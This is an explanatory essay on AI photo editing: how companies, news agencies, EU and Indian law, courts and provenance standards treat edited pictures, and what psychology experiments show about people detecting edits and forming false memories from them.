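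Defenders of AI-generated food pictures have a stronger case than defenders of AI images in most other disputes. Conventional food photographs can also show something no kitchen serves, such as pancakes in motor oil, and customers care about what will arrive on the plate, not what was in front of the camera. Both kinds of picture can mislead them in the same way. However, a restaurant could photograph the dish it actually serves, which would let customers judge the portion in a way they can't from a generated image, however modest the dish looks.

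### Google, Apple and the meaning of a photograph

Google defends AI editing by appealing to memory, which sets its argument apart from Samsung's and the photographers'. Isaac Reynolds, who defended removing a coffee mug on those grounds, told *Wired* that some edits produce a moment "authentic to your memory and to the greater context", though perhaps not to one millisecond. He acknowledged in an interview covered by 9to5Google's *Google Pixel camera lead on how AI recreates memories* that memories are "different from reality". PetaPixel's *If You Care About Photography, Apple’s Approach Should Have You Cheering* (2024) quotes him alongside Samsung and Apple.

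Memory is a sensible standard for a private album, whose owner was there and can decide what to keep. But other people can't check a picture against the owner's memory. If one guest remembers the director at the dinner and another remembers her chair being empty, each could make a picture that matches their own memory, and the two pictures would contradict each other.

Apple seemed to offer a firmer rule in September 2024, when Jon McCormack told *The Verge* that a photograph is a personal celebration of "something that really, actually happened". Android Authority's *Apple and Google disagree on what a photo is* (2024) compared how the two companies handled group portraits. Google's tool combined faces from different shots, while Apple let users choose the best frame from those recorded around one shot.

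MacStories' *Apple's Definition of a "Photo"* welcomed this as an improvement on Samsung's "nihilistic" view and Google's "relativistic" one, but questioned how far Apple would later stretch it. In *What Is a Photo?* (2024), the software developer Michael Tsai noted that the definition was already loose, because McCormack had said only that the event happened, not that the scene in the image did. Tsai saw only "a difference in degree" between Apple's Clean Up, which removes people who were present, and Google's Add Me, which puts people photographed separately into one picture. He thought Add Me was arguably more truthful because it could recreate a moment that had taken place.

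Apple's newer tools make the problem harder to avoid. On a loose reading, a photograph qualifies if the occasion took place. Extend and Reframe then pass, but so do Add Me and the dinner picture with a thirteenth colleague, since there was a dinner. On a strict reading, everything in the picture must have been there. That rules out the thirteenth colleague, but also the potted plant and the man on stage that Apple's test software generated for Allison Johnson. There seems to be no reading that allows all of Apple's tools and excludes Google's.

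Apple relies on limits instead. According to *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, the Photos app generates only background, doesn't alter the main subject's face and prevents Clean Up from removing the main subject. These rules prevent many bad fakes, but they protect only the main subject. Someone can still hide that a colleague came to a dinner by erasing them from the far end of the table.

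Gadget Hacks finds Extend and Clean Up easier to defend than Reframe, because Reframe can change where a person seems to be looking, which alters the record of what happened in front of the lens. McCormack still maintains that a photograph shows something that happened. But he also said, in the interview quoted by 9to5Mac, that the tools let customers "preserve their memories, but also perfect them", which is close to what Reynolds had said.

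Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quotes Google's Reynolds telling *The Verge* in August that a growing number of people want pictures that feel "more authentic or traditional, by their definition". Google responded by giving the Pixel 11 new ways to capture and style pictures. But a traditional style does not show where a picture's content came from, since generated pictures can have that style too.

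### Differences of degree and of kind

AI tools differ from Photoshop in cost, speed and the skill they require, but these are differences of degree. Photoshop made forgery easier than it had been in the darkroom, and AI has made it easier again. Differences of degree can still have large effects, as the growth in fact checks suggests, but anyone who relies on them alone to argue that AI editing is new has to accept that the Photoshop comparison is partly right.

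AI editing differs in kind from conventional editing because of where the new content comes from. Snopes could find the originals behind the picture of Kerry and Fonda because every part of it came from an existing photograph, whereas Welch's syringe has no original. Dufour and colleagues found that fact checks of altered images became less likely to show the original in 2023. They think the spread of AI images, which often have no earlier version, may be part of the reason.

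Painters and computer animators could also make a photograph show things no camera had recorded, but they had to imagine each one first. An AI tool can add details that nobody photographed or imagined.

AI editing can also differ in kind from conventional editing in who chooses the content, though this depends on the edit. Welch named every object he added, so in this respect his picture resembles an ordinary composite. Google's Alex Moriconi made a similar defence in a statement quoted by PetaPixel, saying the company's tools "respect the intent of user prompts". That defence doesn't cover a blank prompt, or a face that changes when the user asked for a brighter candle. Content-Aware Fill and the Xerox copiers also inserted things no one had specified, but these were only copies of what was already there.

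## Where news organisations, platforms and laws draw the line

News organisations, legislators and software companies have written rules about photo editing. Some depend on what changed in the picture, some on whether its meaning changed, and others on which tool made the change, so one rule can permit an edit that another forbids.

### News agencies and a photo contest

The Associated Press (AP) does not alter any elements of its photographs, so it does not let staff use generative AI to add or remove them, according to guidance that Poynter (2023) reported in August. AP may distribute an AI-generated picture that is itself the subject of a news story, but the caption has to label it as AI-generated.

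AP's general photo standards allow cropping, dodging and burning, removing sensor dust, and the tone and colour correction needed for accurate reproduction. They forbid removing red eye, even though the camera's flash causes it and nobody at the scene saw it. The AI rule does not mention noise reduction, so an editor would have to judge whether the software had changed any element of the picture.

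Reuters tightened its rules after the scandal over the smoke Adnan Hajj added to a photograph. Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers* describes the training and guidelines that editor-in-chief David Schlesinger announced the following January. Reuters told CBS News that its staff used Photoshop to crop, resize and balance tone and colour, and used the cloning tool only to clear dust. A copy of the rules on the website Fotoferia forbids disguising parts of an image by changing its tones. This rule would prohibit the contrast setting that made the waiter disappear into the dark doorway.

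In November 2015 Reuters went further and told freelancers to send only pictures that their cameras originally saved as JPEGs, with minimal processing such as cropping and correcting levels, according to The Baron's *Reuters bans raw photo formats* (2015). This rules out developing a raw file with AI noise reduction on a computer. It also leaves more of the processing to the camera. That was a reasonable precaution in 2015, but a camera with an AI module can now add invented detail to the JPEG before the photographer edits it.

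World Press Photo runs a leading contest for news photography. Its *What counts as manipulation*, written for the 2026 contest, permits colour changes unless they shift hues significantly or hide information. Entrants may remove sensor dust, but not shadows, small objects or marks on someone's body. They may not copy material at the edge of a picture to allow a neater crop. Using generative fill leads to automatic disqualification. AI noise reduction is acceptable up to a point that the organisers and jury decide, but any AI enlargement, including with Adobe's Super Resolution or Topaz Photo AI, breaks the rules.

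World Press Photo bans enlargement because the software introduces new information, but noise reduction can do that too. In a very dark photograph, noise reduction software may have to estimate most of the fine detail. The contest's rule is therefore more useful for sorting tools than for determining whether software added information to a particular picture. The jury can correct for this by judging how much the noise reduction changed the picture.

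These organisations reject pictures that break a standard, whether or not they deceived anyone about an event. In March 2024 several agencies withdrew a family photograph of the Princess of Wales because of visible editing errors, including one at her daughter's sleeve. The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited* points out that this did not make the photograph fake or AI-generated. The agencies sell pictures as records, so being unable to vouch for this one was reason enough to withdraw it.

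### The EU's exception for standard editing

The European Union's AI Act regulates the marking of AI pictures but does not restrict photographers' edits. Article 50(2), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. An amending law that took effect on 27 July gave those systems the extra time (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

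The duty does not apply where an AI system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where it does not substantially change the material the user supplied or its "semantics" (its meaning). Uses that the law authorises for investigating crime are also exempt.

In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the content in a way that affects "its meaning, style or intent". The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will use them to decide whether companies have complied.

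Their examples of exempt edits include minor colour correction, sharpening, noise reduction and the removal of red eye or dust spots. Edits that require marking include replacing a face, changing a person's body shape or skin colour, adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning, and darkening a picture so much that its message changes. If *Time* had used AI to darken O.J. Simpson's face, the company behind the tool would probably have had to mark the result, but Article 50 does not cover an artist working by hand.

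Some examples are hard to reconcile with the definition. The Commission exempts "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation", which means making a picture taller or wider by generating material at its edges. The conference employee who expanded Elizabeth Laraki's portrait wanted to do exactly that, but the result showed her blouse open. The change to her clothing would presumably take the image outside the exemption, even though the same function could have added only a harmless strip of wall.

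The guidelines also exempt colourising black-and-white pictures. If the dinner photograph were black and white, the software would have to guess the colour of each guest's tie, and a red tie could come out green. According to the law firm Covington, a May draft of the Commission's guidelines required marking for both colourising pictures and removing objects. The final version requires marking for removals only when they change the picture's meaning.

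A test based on whether an edit changes a picture's meaning works for someone who knows what the picture is for. But the company providing the tool has to apply the test before anyone has posted the picture. Erasing a stranger from a beach photograph may tidy a holiday picture or hide a witness. Software cannot determine which from the pixels, so a cautious company may mark every removal.

Article 50(4) separately requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes visibly. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and that someone could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The user need not intend to deceive anyone. The Commission also counts things that could plausibly exist, so the picture of the veiled airport officer could qualify even though nobody has identified a real officer like her. Removing a passer-by may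 be too minor a change to create a deepfake, but the guidelines are stricter about the backgrounds of news photographs.

The EU's definition also covers more than fabricated events because it uses the words "authentic or truthful". If a generated picture happened to match the real dinner, it would not show a fabricated event, but it would still falsely appear authentic if the restaurant advertised it as a photograph.

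The Act does not require people to label deepfakes they make in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, even when they post them on social media. The tool's provider must still mark the file, so the Act relies on that hidden mark for many of the anonymous fakes that fact-checkers deal with.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to Faegre Drinker, the Commission confirmed in July that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, although signing it does not guarantee compliance. The code had about 190 signatories by the end of that month, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Companies that follow the code generally attach digitally signed metadata and put an invisible watermark in the picture, because no single marking technique was good enough.

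### India's rules on synthetic media

India's amended rules for internet companies took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover audio and pictures created or altered with a computer that show a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real. The definition includes pictures made with conventional software, so it would cover a convincing Photoshop composite of John Kerry and Jane Fonda, but the EU's marking rule would not.

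India's rules exclude routine or good-faith editing, such as enhancement, technical correction, colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression. The edit must not materially alter, distort or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original. The rules also exclude work done solely to improve things such as accessibility, clarity or quality, provided that it does not generate or alter any material part of the content. The enhanced still of Alex Pretti's shooting would fail both conditions because the software turned a phone into a gun, even if the person using it only wanted a clearer picture.

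Companies whose tools make synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent record in the file. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the government dropped that requirement.

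### Enhanced video in court

Courts use an older test for doubtful pictures, requiring the person offering one to show that the method behind it is reliable. In *Washington v. Puloka*, prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle in 2021. He said he acted in self-defence, and his lawyers offered a phone video of the shooting that a videographer had enhanced with AI software from Topaz Labs. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original.

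On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced video, though the jury could still see the original. Courts in Washington State admit evidence from a new scientific technique only if specialists in the field generally accept the technique, and he found that forensic video analysts did not accept this one. He wrote that the software used opaque methods to represent what the model "thinks" should be shown. He also expected the video to confuse the issues and lead to a trial within the trial about how the software worked.

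The decision does not bind other courts or exclude all processed video. An analyst who brightens a recording can state the arithmetic and repeat it in front of a jury. Puloka's side could not explain a particular pixel's value in the same way.

Later cases and proposals cover more than enhanced footage. In September 2025, in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video as witness testimony and dismissed their case. Louisiana passed a law that year requiring lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check whether their evidence is authentic. A federal committee published a draft Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it. The draft would have made little difference to Puloka, whose lawyers called a witness to support the video, but it would stop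 someone from avoiding the reliability test by submitting the output without an expert.

### How provenance data works

In the Puloka case, everyone knew that the video had been through AI software and had the original for comparison. A picture on social media usually arrives with neither. Provenance data can carry some of that history inside the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies call the resulting records Content Credentials. For the dinner photograph, the process would run as follows:

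1. When the photographer presses the button, the camera computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the picture data. Changing a single pixel by one level produces a completely different hash. The camera puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and device, then signs the record with a secret key.
2. The photographer opens the file in an editing program that supports the standard, corrects the white balance and crops the picture. The program lists both actions, computes a hash of the new version, signs the new record and keeps the camera's record inside it.
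3. A newspaper's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then uses a public key to check the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted companies. If someone has since pasted in a thirteenth guest without updating the record, the hashes won't match.
4. Someone takes a screenshot of the published picture, or uploads it to a website that discards the extra data. The new file contains the same twelve guests but no record.

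A missing record doesn't prove that a photograph is fake, since most genuine photographs have never had one. A valid record proves that a particular company's device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The scene could still have been staged, and the record is only as reliable as the signing device. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6 III camera after a user used the multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a picture it had not taken.

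The list of edits also does not restore the earlier picture, which the recovery method of Masud and colleagues would do. The Commission lets companies use provenance records to comply with the EU's rules but does not require them to record each change, and it only encourages platforms to preserve the marks in files that users upload.

### Watermarks and source categories

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is in the pixels. In Google's SynthID, one neural network slightly changes the picture's colours, and a second learns to detect the pattern even after someone has cropped or compressed the image. SynthID has helped expose several fakes, including the enhanced still of Pretti. But Google has acknowledged that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, may be too small for SynthID to label.

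A detected watermark also reveals little about what the AI did, because it could come from a wholly generated scene or from a real photograph with one altered object. There is no watermark if someone used a tool that does not add one or edited the image by copying pixels by hand.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, has a vocabulary for recording how a picture was made. It distinguishes a picture captured by a digital camera from one that merges several frames, as phones do. It also has separate categories for pictures with minor corrections by non-generative software, pictures edited with generative AI, and pictures created by generative AI. A program can write the category into the file's metadata, where a website can read it.

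These categories describe an image's origin well, but not how serious an edit is. Removing a speck of dust with a generative tool puts a photograph in the same category as adding the thirteenth colleague. Meta ran into this problem when it turned such data into a single public label.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began putting the label "Made with AI" on pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it found industry-standard signals of AI in the file, or when users disclosed it. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of an old basketball game and suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. Other photographers found that removing a tiny blemish with Photoshop's generative fill also triggered the label.

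The problem was partly that "made" was the wrong word for a photograph with one retouched speck, but the signals also depended more on the tool than on the result. According to CAPA's *AI Tool Guidelines* (2025), a list from a Canadian photography association, Photoshop adds Content Credentials when someone uses generative fill or expands the frame with AI, but not when they use the clone stamp, noise reduction or the remove tool with generative AI switched off. Using generative fill on a dust spot would therefore trigger a label, even though an editor could clone a guest out of the dinner photograph without triggering one.

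Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that AI had only edited, but kept it in plain view for those it detected as wholly generated. This spared photographers like Souza a prominent label, but it also made the label less visible on serious edits. The false tears on Nekima Levy Armstrong's face changed only a small part of a real photograph, so the label for such a picture would have been in the menu even if Meta had correctly detected the edit.

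### Four edits under the same rules

The differences are easiest to see by applying each set of rules to the same edits. Here, "white balance" means an ordinary correction, and "face swap" means putting one real person's face on another's body.

| Rule or record | White balance | AI noise reduction | Removing an object | Face swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Allows | Does not mention; no element may change | Forbids | Forbids |
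| Reuters | Allows | Not in its list of minimal processing | Forbids, except for dust | Forbids |
| World Press Photo, 2026 | Allows, within limits | Allows, within limits | Forbids, except for dust | Forbids |
| EU marking duty, if AI does the edit | No mark | No mark if the meaning stays the same | Mark if the meaning changes | Mark |
| India's labelling rules | No label | No label if the meaning stays the same | Label if it materially changes the meaning and looks real | Label if it looks real |
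| Content Credentials in Photoshop, per CAPA | None | None | Only with a generative tool | Only with a generative tool |

The rules are nearly the same for white balance and face swaps, and differ most over removing an object. News agencies forbid it because they can't know which detail a reader will later need, and a photographer who breaks the rule can lose work. The laws also cover holiday pictures and advertisements, where a ban like AP's would be absurd, so they depend on whether an edit changes a picture's meaning. Photoshop's record doesn't depend on meaning, so it is easy to automate but a poor guide to whether anyone was misled.

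### Sorting pictures into four classes

When a picture has no record or watermark, a forensic program has to work from the pixels. Most such programs label a picture real or fake. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real or Fake*, object that this confuses how a picture was processed with whether what it shows is false. Their system, 2CAP, sorts images into four classes: camera photographs, AI-retouched photographs, locally altered photographs and fully synthetic pictures.

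In this system, "retouched" means that AI has changed the look of the whole picture, such as its background blur or colour temperature, with the aim of keeping its content. Li and colleagues call a picture "tampered" if part of it has been altered by inserting, removing or replacing something.

2CAP analyses each picture with two neural networks. One detects fine traces left by cameras and processing, and the other represents the people, objects and scene. A retouched portrait should lose many of the camera traces but still show the same person. An inserted object should also change the content in one place. A third network combines the two analyses and classifies the picture.

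Li and colleagues compared it with ten other detectors on 3,200 images, 800 from each class. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's images that a detector finds with how often it is right when it assigns an image to that class. A perfect score is 1.

| Class | 2CAP | Best of the ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Camera photograph | 0.836 | 0.638 |
| AI-retouched | 0.964 | 0.868 |
| Locally altered | 0.899 | 0.777 |
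| Fully synthetic | 0.926 | 0.871 |

The camera class has the lowest score, which matters because most photographs people take belong to it. If the program's two kinds of error were balanced, a score of 0.836 would mean that it put about 1,600 of every 10,000 camera photographs into another class. A platform that used it would wrongly flag those genuine photographs, repeating Meta's problem on a larger scale.

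2CAP's excellent score for retouching may be unreliable, because all the retouched pictures came from one dataset and 2CAP may have learned to recognise that dataset. One hint of this is that a version using only the content network still scored 0.914 on retouched pictures, although retouching was supposed to leave the content alone. That network may have detected the blur and colour, or the dataset's scenes may have looked different from the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences between sources could affect the results, and that they have not shown that 2CAP works on pictures retouched by another AI tool.

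The comparison with other detectors was also not fully equal, because 2CAP had additional training and the team had looked at the test images during earlier development. On a separate collection of camera photographs that the system had not trained on, 2CAP did worse than all ten competitors. Its average squared error was 0.394, where 0 is perfect. A program that gave every photograph a 50% chance of coming from a camera would have scored 0.25.

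The system can also compare a suspect picture with a trusted original, which may suit newsrooms better. Li and colleagues gave 400 such pairs to four chatbot models from OpenAI and Google, released in 2024 and 2025, first without 2CAP's measurements and then with them. The measurements made all four models better at identifying the type of change. GPT-4o, for example, went from 84.4% to 89.8%.

The team then applied a mock policy that accepted most edits but rejected those that changed a face or added, removed or replaced a person. Human reviewers had judged that 35 of the 400 pairs broke this policy. The policy checker caught 31 of them using GPT-4o's descriptions alone and 33 with 2CAP's help. A news agency could run this kind of check on its own photographers' work because it can ask them for the original files, which an anonymous account that posts a picture of an airport officer is unlikely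 to supply.

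## What altered pictures do to belief and memory

Most people who see a suspicious picture don't have the original file or forensic software, so they judge it by eye. Psychologists were already testing how well this works before AI editing became common.

### Spotting edits made by hand

In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) showed 707 people ten photographs each, online and with no time limit. Five were originals. Nightingale had altered the other five by hand in an editing program, for example by removing wrinkles, adding a boat to a river, bending part of a bridge, or flipping a face so that its shadows fell on the wrong side. People recognised 60% of the altered photographs but also said that 28% of the originals were altered.

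Participants did better with physically impossible changes, such as the bent bridge, than with plausible ones, such as the boat. Even people who correctly called a photograph altered often could not say where. Overall, participants located 45% of the alterations on a nine-square grid, compared with the 24% expected from guessing.

In a second experiment, with new photographs, 659 people had to point to the most likely place for an alteration in every picture, even those they thought were genuine. They identified 65% of the altered photographs but also judged 42% of the originals to be altered. The search seems to have made them more suspicious but no better at telling altered photographs from originals.

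To separate these two things, psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of genuine pictures called fake)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who calls every picture fake catches all the fakes but shows no ability to tell them from real pictures, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The percentages give a d′ of about 0.84 for the first experiment and 0.59 for the second. Nightingale and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and got slightly lower figures, 0.80 and 0.56.

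Errors in shadows and reflections can reveal that a photo has been altered, because both have to obey geometry. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven further experiments in which people noticed large errors more often than small ones but did poorly overall. Viewers will probably miss a slight error in the shadow of a pasted figure.

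### Spotting AI pictures and AI edits

Studies differ widely on how well people can identify wholly generated pictures. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that people correctly identified 76% of AI-generated pictures and 74% of real photographs. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão tested 165 people, who were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, and people spent about seven seconds on each.

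The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference. Before the researchers excluded some of the data, accuracy in the experiment with the higher average ranged from 32% on the most convincing generated picture to 99% on the least convincing. Both experiments predate the newest image generators, which presumably make fewer obvious mistakes.

Experiments with AI-edited photographs found similar difficulties. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a test in which 153 people from ten countries each judged 20 pictures. They caught 63.8% of photographs in which AI had filled an area, and wrongly called 28.4% of real photographs edited. When the researchers restored the original pixels everywhere outside the filled area, people caught only 56.2%. Apparently they had been reacting partly to faint damage in the rest of the picture, like the damage Joe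 Rosensteel found with Apple's tools. A tool that leaves the surrounding pixels alone preserves more of the photograph but also removes this sign of editing.

| Pictures judged | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by hand, first experiment | 60% | 28% | 0.84 |
| Edited by hand, second experiment | 65% | 42% | 0.59 |
| Wholly AI-generated | 76% | 26% | 1.35 |
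| AI-edited | 64% | 28% | 0.92 |
| AI-edited, with the original pixels restored around the edit | 56% | 28% | 0.73 |

People's ability to spot an edit can depend more on its content than its size. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) used AI to replace objects in 60 photographs with plausible or absurd substitutes. In one bedroom scene, a dog became a cat or a toaster, and the bed became an ottoman or a surfboard. The 59 participants judged edited pictures correctly 841 times out of 1,704, about 49%. Absurd substitutes roughly doubled the odds of recognising an edit, while the effect of size on judgements was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

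Deng also tracked people's eyes through their webcams, which is imprecise but shows roughly where they looked. People looked at the edited area in 1,381 of the 1,704 cases, so at least 540 of their 863 mistakes came after they had looked at the false object. Viewers have no reason to suspect an ordinary object, such as a cat on a bedroom floor.

Studies of image inpainting have also asked people to mark the edit. In *SAGI* (2025), people were right 69% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time on edits that an assessment method had classed as deceiving. The boxes they drew scored 0.15 for overlap with the real edits, where 1 is a perfect match, while a retrained detection program scored 0.68.

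### Whether small edits are harder to spot

Small edits may be harder to spot than wholly generated pictures because they have less generated area in which a mistake could appear. If each tenth of a generated picture independently has a 10% chance of containing a visible mistake, the whole picture has about a 65% chance of containing at least one, while an edit covering a tenth of a photograph has a 10% chance. But an edit has to match the real photograph around it, whereas a wholly generated picture only has to be consistent with itself. A mismatch in grain or lighting can therefore expose the edit.

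The evidence suggests that people miss about half of plausible AI edits and that the best wholly generated pictures can be at least as hard to spot. This conclusion is narrower than the first argument, which the table seems to favour because people did better with wholly generated pictures than with edited ones. But the experiments used different pictures and different people, and Pavão's 54% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.2 if the mistakes were evenly divided, which is worse than any result for edited photographs.

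The figures also do not show that AI edits fool people more often than manual ones. The d′ values for the two kinds of edit overlap, but a direct comparison would need the same scenes edited both ways.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites 2023 research by Labajová that found people were much worse at recognising AI-generated material than they thought.

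Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, found that people were more likely to believe false headlines when the accompanying AI images looked realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. The false tears on Nekima Levy Armstrong's face fit this description because they appeared to prove what the altered picture implied about her. Guo and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that paying attention to an image's properties lowered belief in false headlines specifically.

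### The balloon ride

A false picture can change people's beliefs about their own past as well as their beliefs about the news. In 2002 Kimberley Wade and three colleagues published an experiment that Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026) describes in detail. Relatives of 20 young adults in New Zealand supplied childhood photographs of the participants and confirmed that they had never been in a hot air balloon. For each participant, the researchers used Photoshop to move the child and at least one family member from a photograph into a balloon basket, then put the composite in a booklet with three genuine photographs.

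An interviewer asked each person about all four pictures three times over one to two weeks. By the end, ten of the 20 reported some memory of the balloon ride. Four had what the researchers called clear false memories, meaning they said they remembered the ride and consistently added details the picture did not show. The other six elaborated on the picture, such as by describing feelings or who was there, but did not say they remembered the flight itself.

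On average, the ten were 44.5% confident that the ride had happened, and the four with clear false memories were 66.7% confident. For real events that people remembered, the average was 90.8%.

These results came from the picture combined with prompting to remember. At first, almost no one recalled the balloon ride. The interviewer then reassured participants that people often fail to retrieve childhood events, and asked them to close their eyes and imagine the basket, the weather and the view over the side. By the end of the first interview, seven people reported some memory of the ride, but only one reported a clear memory. Participants also took the booklet home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember.

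Fstoppers attributes less than a third of the false memories to the doctored image. The experiment could not establish that share by itself, because every participant both saw the picture and was interviewed. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a second group that had the same interviews without the picture.

Studies that used a false story instead of a picture offer a rough comparison. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacquie Pickrell told 24 people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, and 25% came to report remembering it. The average across similar studies before 2002 was 30%, about 20 percentage points lower than in the photograph study. How much of that difference came from the photograph is uncertain, because the study had only 20 people and its result of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

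Later repeats narrowed the gap between the shopping-mall and balloon studies. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) cites a larger repeat of the shopping-mall study that reached 35%. A Norwegian team repeated the balloon study with a faked picture of a Viking ship ride, and eight of its 20 subjects (40%) reported false beliefs or memories. It is unclear how much the doctored photograph contributed.

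Even a genuine photograph can help create a false memory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Photoshop Your Past* describes a 2005 review that found both doctored and undoctored pictures can distort people's beliefs about their own pasts. A real school photograph, for example, might help someone imagine a prank that never happened.

### Doctored pictures of public events

In a 2007 study, Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus showed people in Italy either original or altered pictures of two well-known protests. One picture showed a lone man standing in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, and the altered version also had crowds of onlookers along the road. The other showed peaceful demonstrators at a 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war, and the altered version also had riot police and a masked protester among them.

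People who saw the Beijing picture with added crowds gave higher estimates of how many had taken part. Those who saw the altered Rome picture remembered the march as more violent and said they would be less inclined to join such protests in future. Nightingale and colleagues cite the study as evidence that doctored photographs can alter memory.

However, some of these answers may have been inferences rather than memories. Someone who knows little about the march in Rome and has just seen a picture of riot police can reasonably conclude that there was trouble. The harm is much the same, since the person now has a false belief about a real event, but the picture may have filled a gap in their knowledge without changing any memory.

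### AI edits and false memories

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested AI edits on 200 people in the United States. Everyone looked at 24 photographs for about five seconds each, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a different second set. One group saw the original photographs again. Another saw versions in which the researchers had used Photoshop's AI to alter 12 of the 24, for instance by changing a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. A third group saw five-second AI videos made from the original pictures, and the fourth saw videos of the same length made from the edited ones.

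Finally, everyone answered a question about each original picture, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling. A masked version showed which scene the question was about without revealing the answer. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and the researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory.

| Second set of pictures | Wrong answers about the 12 test photographs | Average confidence in wrong answers, from 1 to 7 |
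|---|---|---|
| Originals again | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 5.4 |

The edited photographs added about one and a half wrong answers out of 12, and turning them into videos added almost one more. Among the still pictures, edits to people had the largest effect, raising wrong answers from 19% to 42%, while edits to objects raised them only from 16% to 21%.

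The evidence on confidence is weaker. Only the people who saw videos of the edited photographs were reliably more confident in their wrong answers than those who saw the originals again.

The comparison may also exaggerate the damage. The first group saw the correct details again just before the test, so part of the difference may come from that repetition. A group that saw no second set would have given a fairer baseline. Someone who had glanced at the wedding for five seconds may also never have noticed the bride's mouth, in which case the edited picture supplied a detail they lacked. A guest who had danced with her would be harder to mislead because they would remember her face better.

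People can also remember the edited picture accurately but forget where they saw it. BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* compares this to recognising an actor without being able to name another film they have been in. The memory outlasts the "tag" that records its source. In the experiment, a person might clearly recall a smiling bride but wrongly think she appeared in the first set.

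The instructions told all four groups to expect "filtered" versions, and a label described the second set as enhanced. The label did not prevent the errors, and because every group saw it, the experiment can't show whether it reduced them. "Enhanced" is also a poor warning that a military vehicle is fake, since many people will take it to mean better colours.

### The study behind the October 2026 headlines

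In October 2026 several outlets reported that AI pictures were distorting people's memories. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, called the MIT study recent. Yildirim (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, drew on an interview MIT professor Pattie Maes gave to The Washington Post. According to Montoro (2026), in *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que recordamos*, Maes's team showed 24 photographs to 200 people, then showed some of the participants versions with altered expressions and added soldiers.

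These details match the experiment by Pataranutaporn, Maes and colleagues, who released it as a preprint in September 2024 and published it at a conference in April 2025. The results were already two years old at the time of the interview.

### AI compared with other ways of misleading people

Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not include a group that saw edits made by hand, and no published experiment seems to have compared AI edits with equally convincing manual ones. There is little reason to expect a difference, because if two pictures show the same false smile equally well, the software used to make them should not affect what a viewer remembers. An "AI" label might make some people more careful, but that would be an effect of the label rather than the editing method.

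People may form false memories without seeing a false picture. Gillian Murphy led a study that used deepfake videos to persuade people that imaginary films existed. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that the videos misled people no more effectively than written descriptions did. Murphy did not consider the findings "especially concerning", though she accepted that deepfakes might do more harm if they spread widely or stayed in people's minds longer. In a 2025 study that Yildirim describes, deepfakes and AI-written texts both created false memories of invented political scandals and reduced people's intention to vote.

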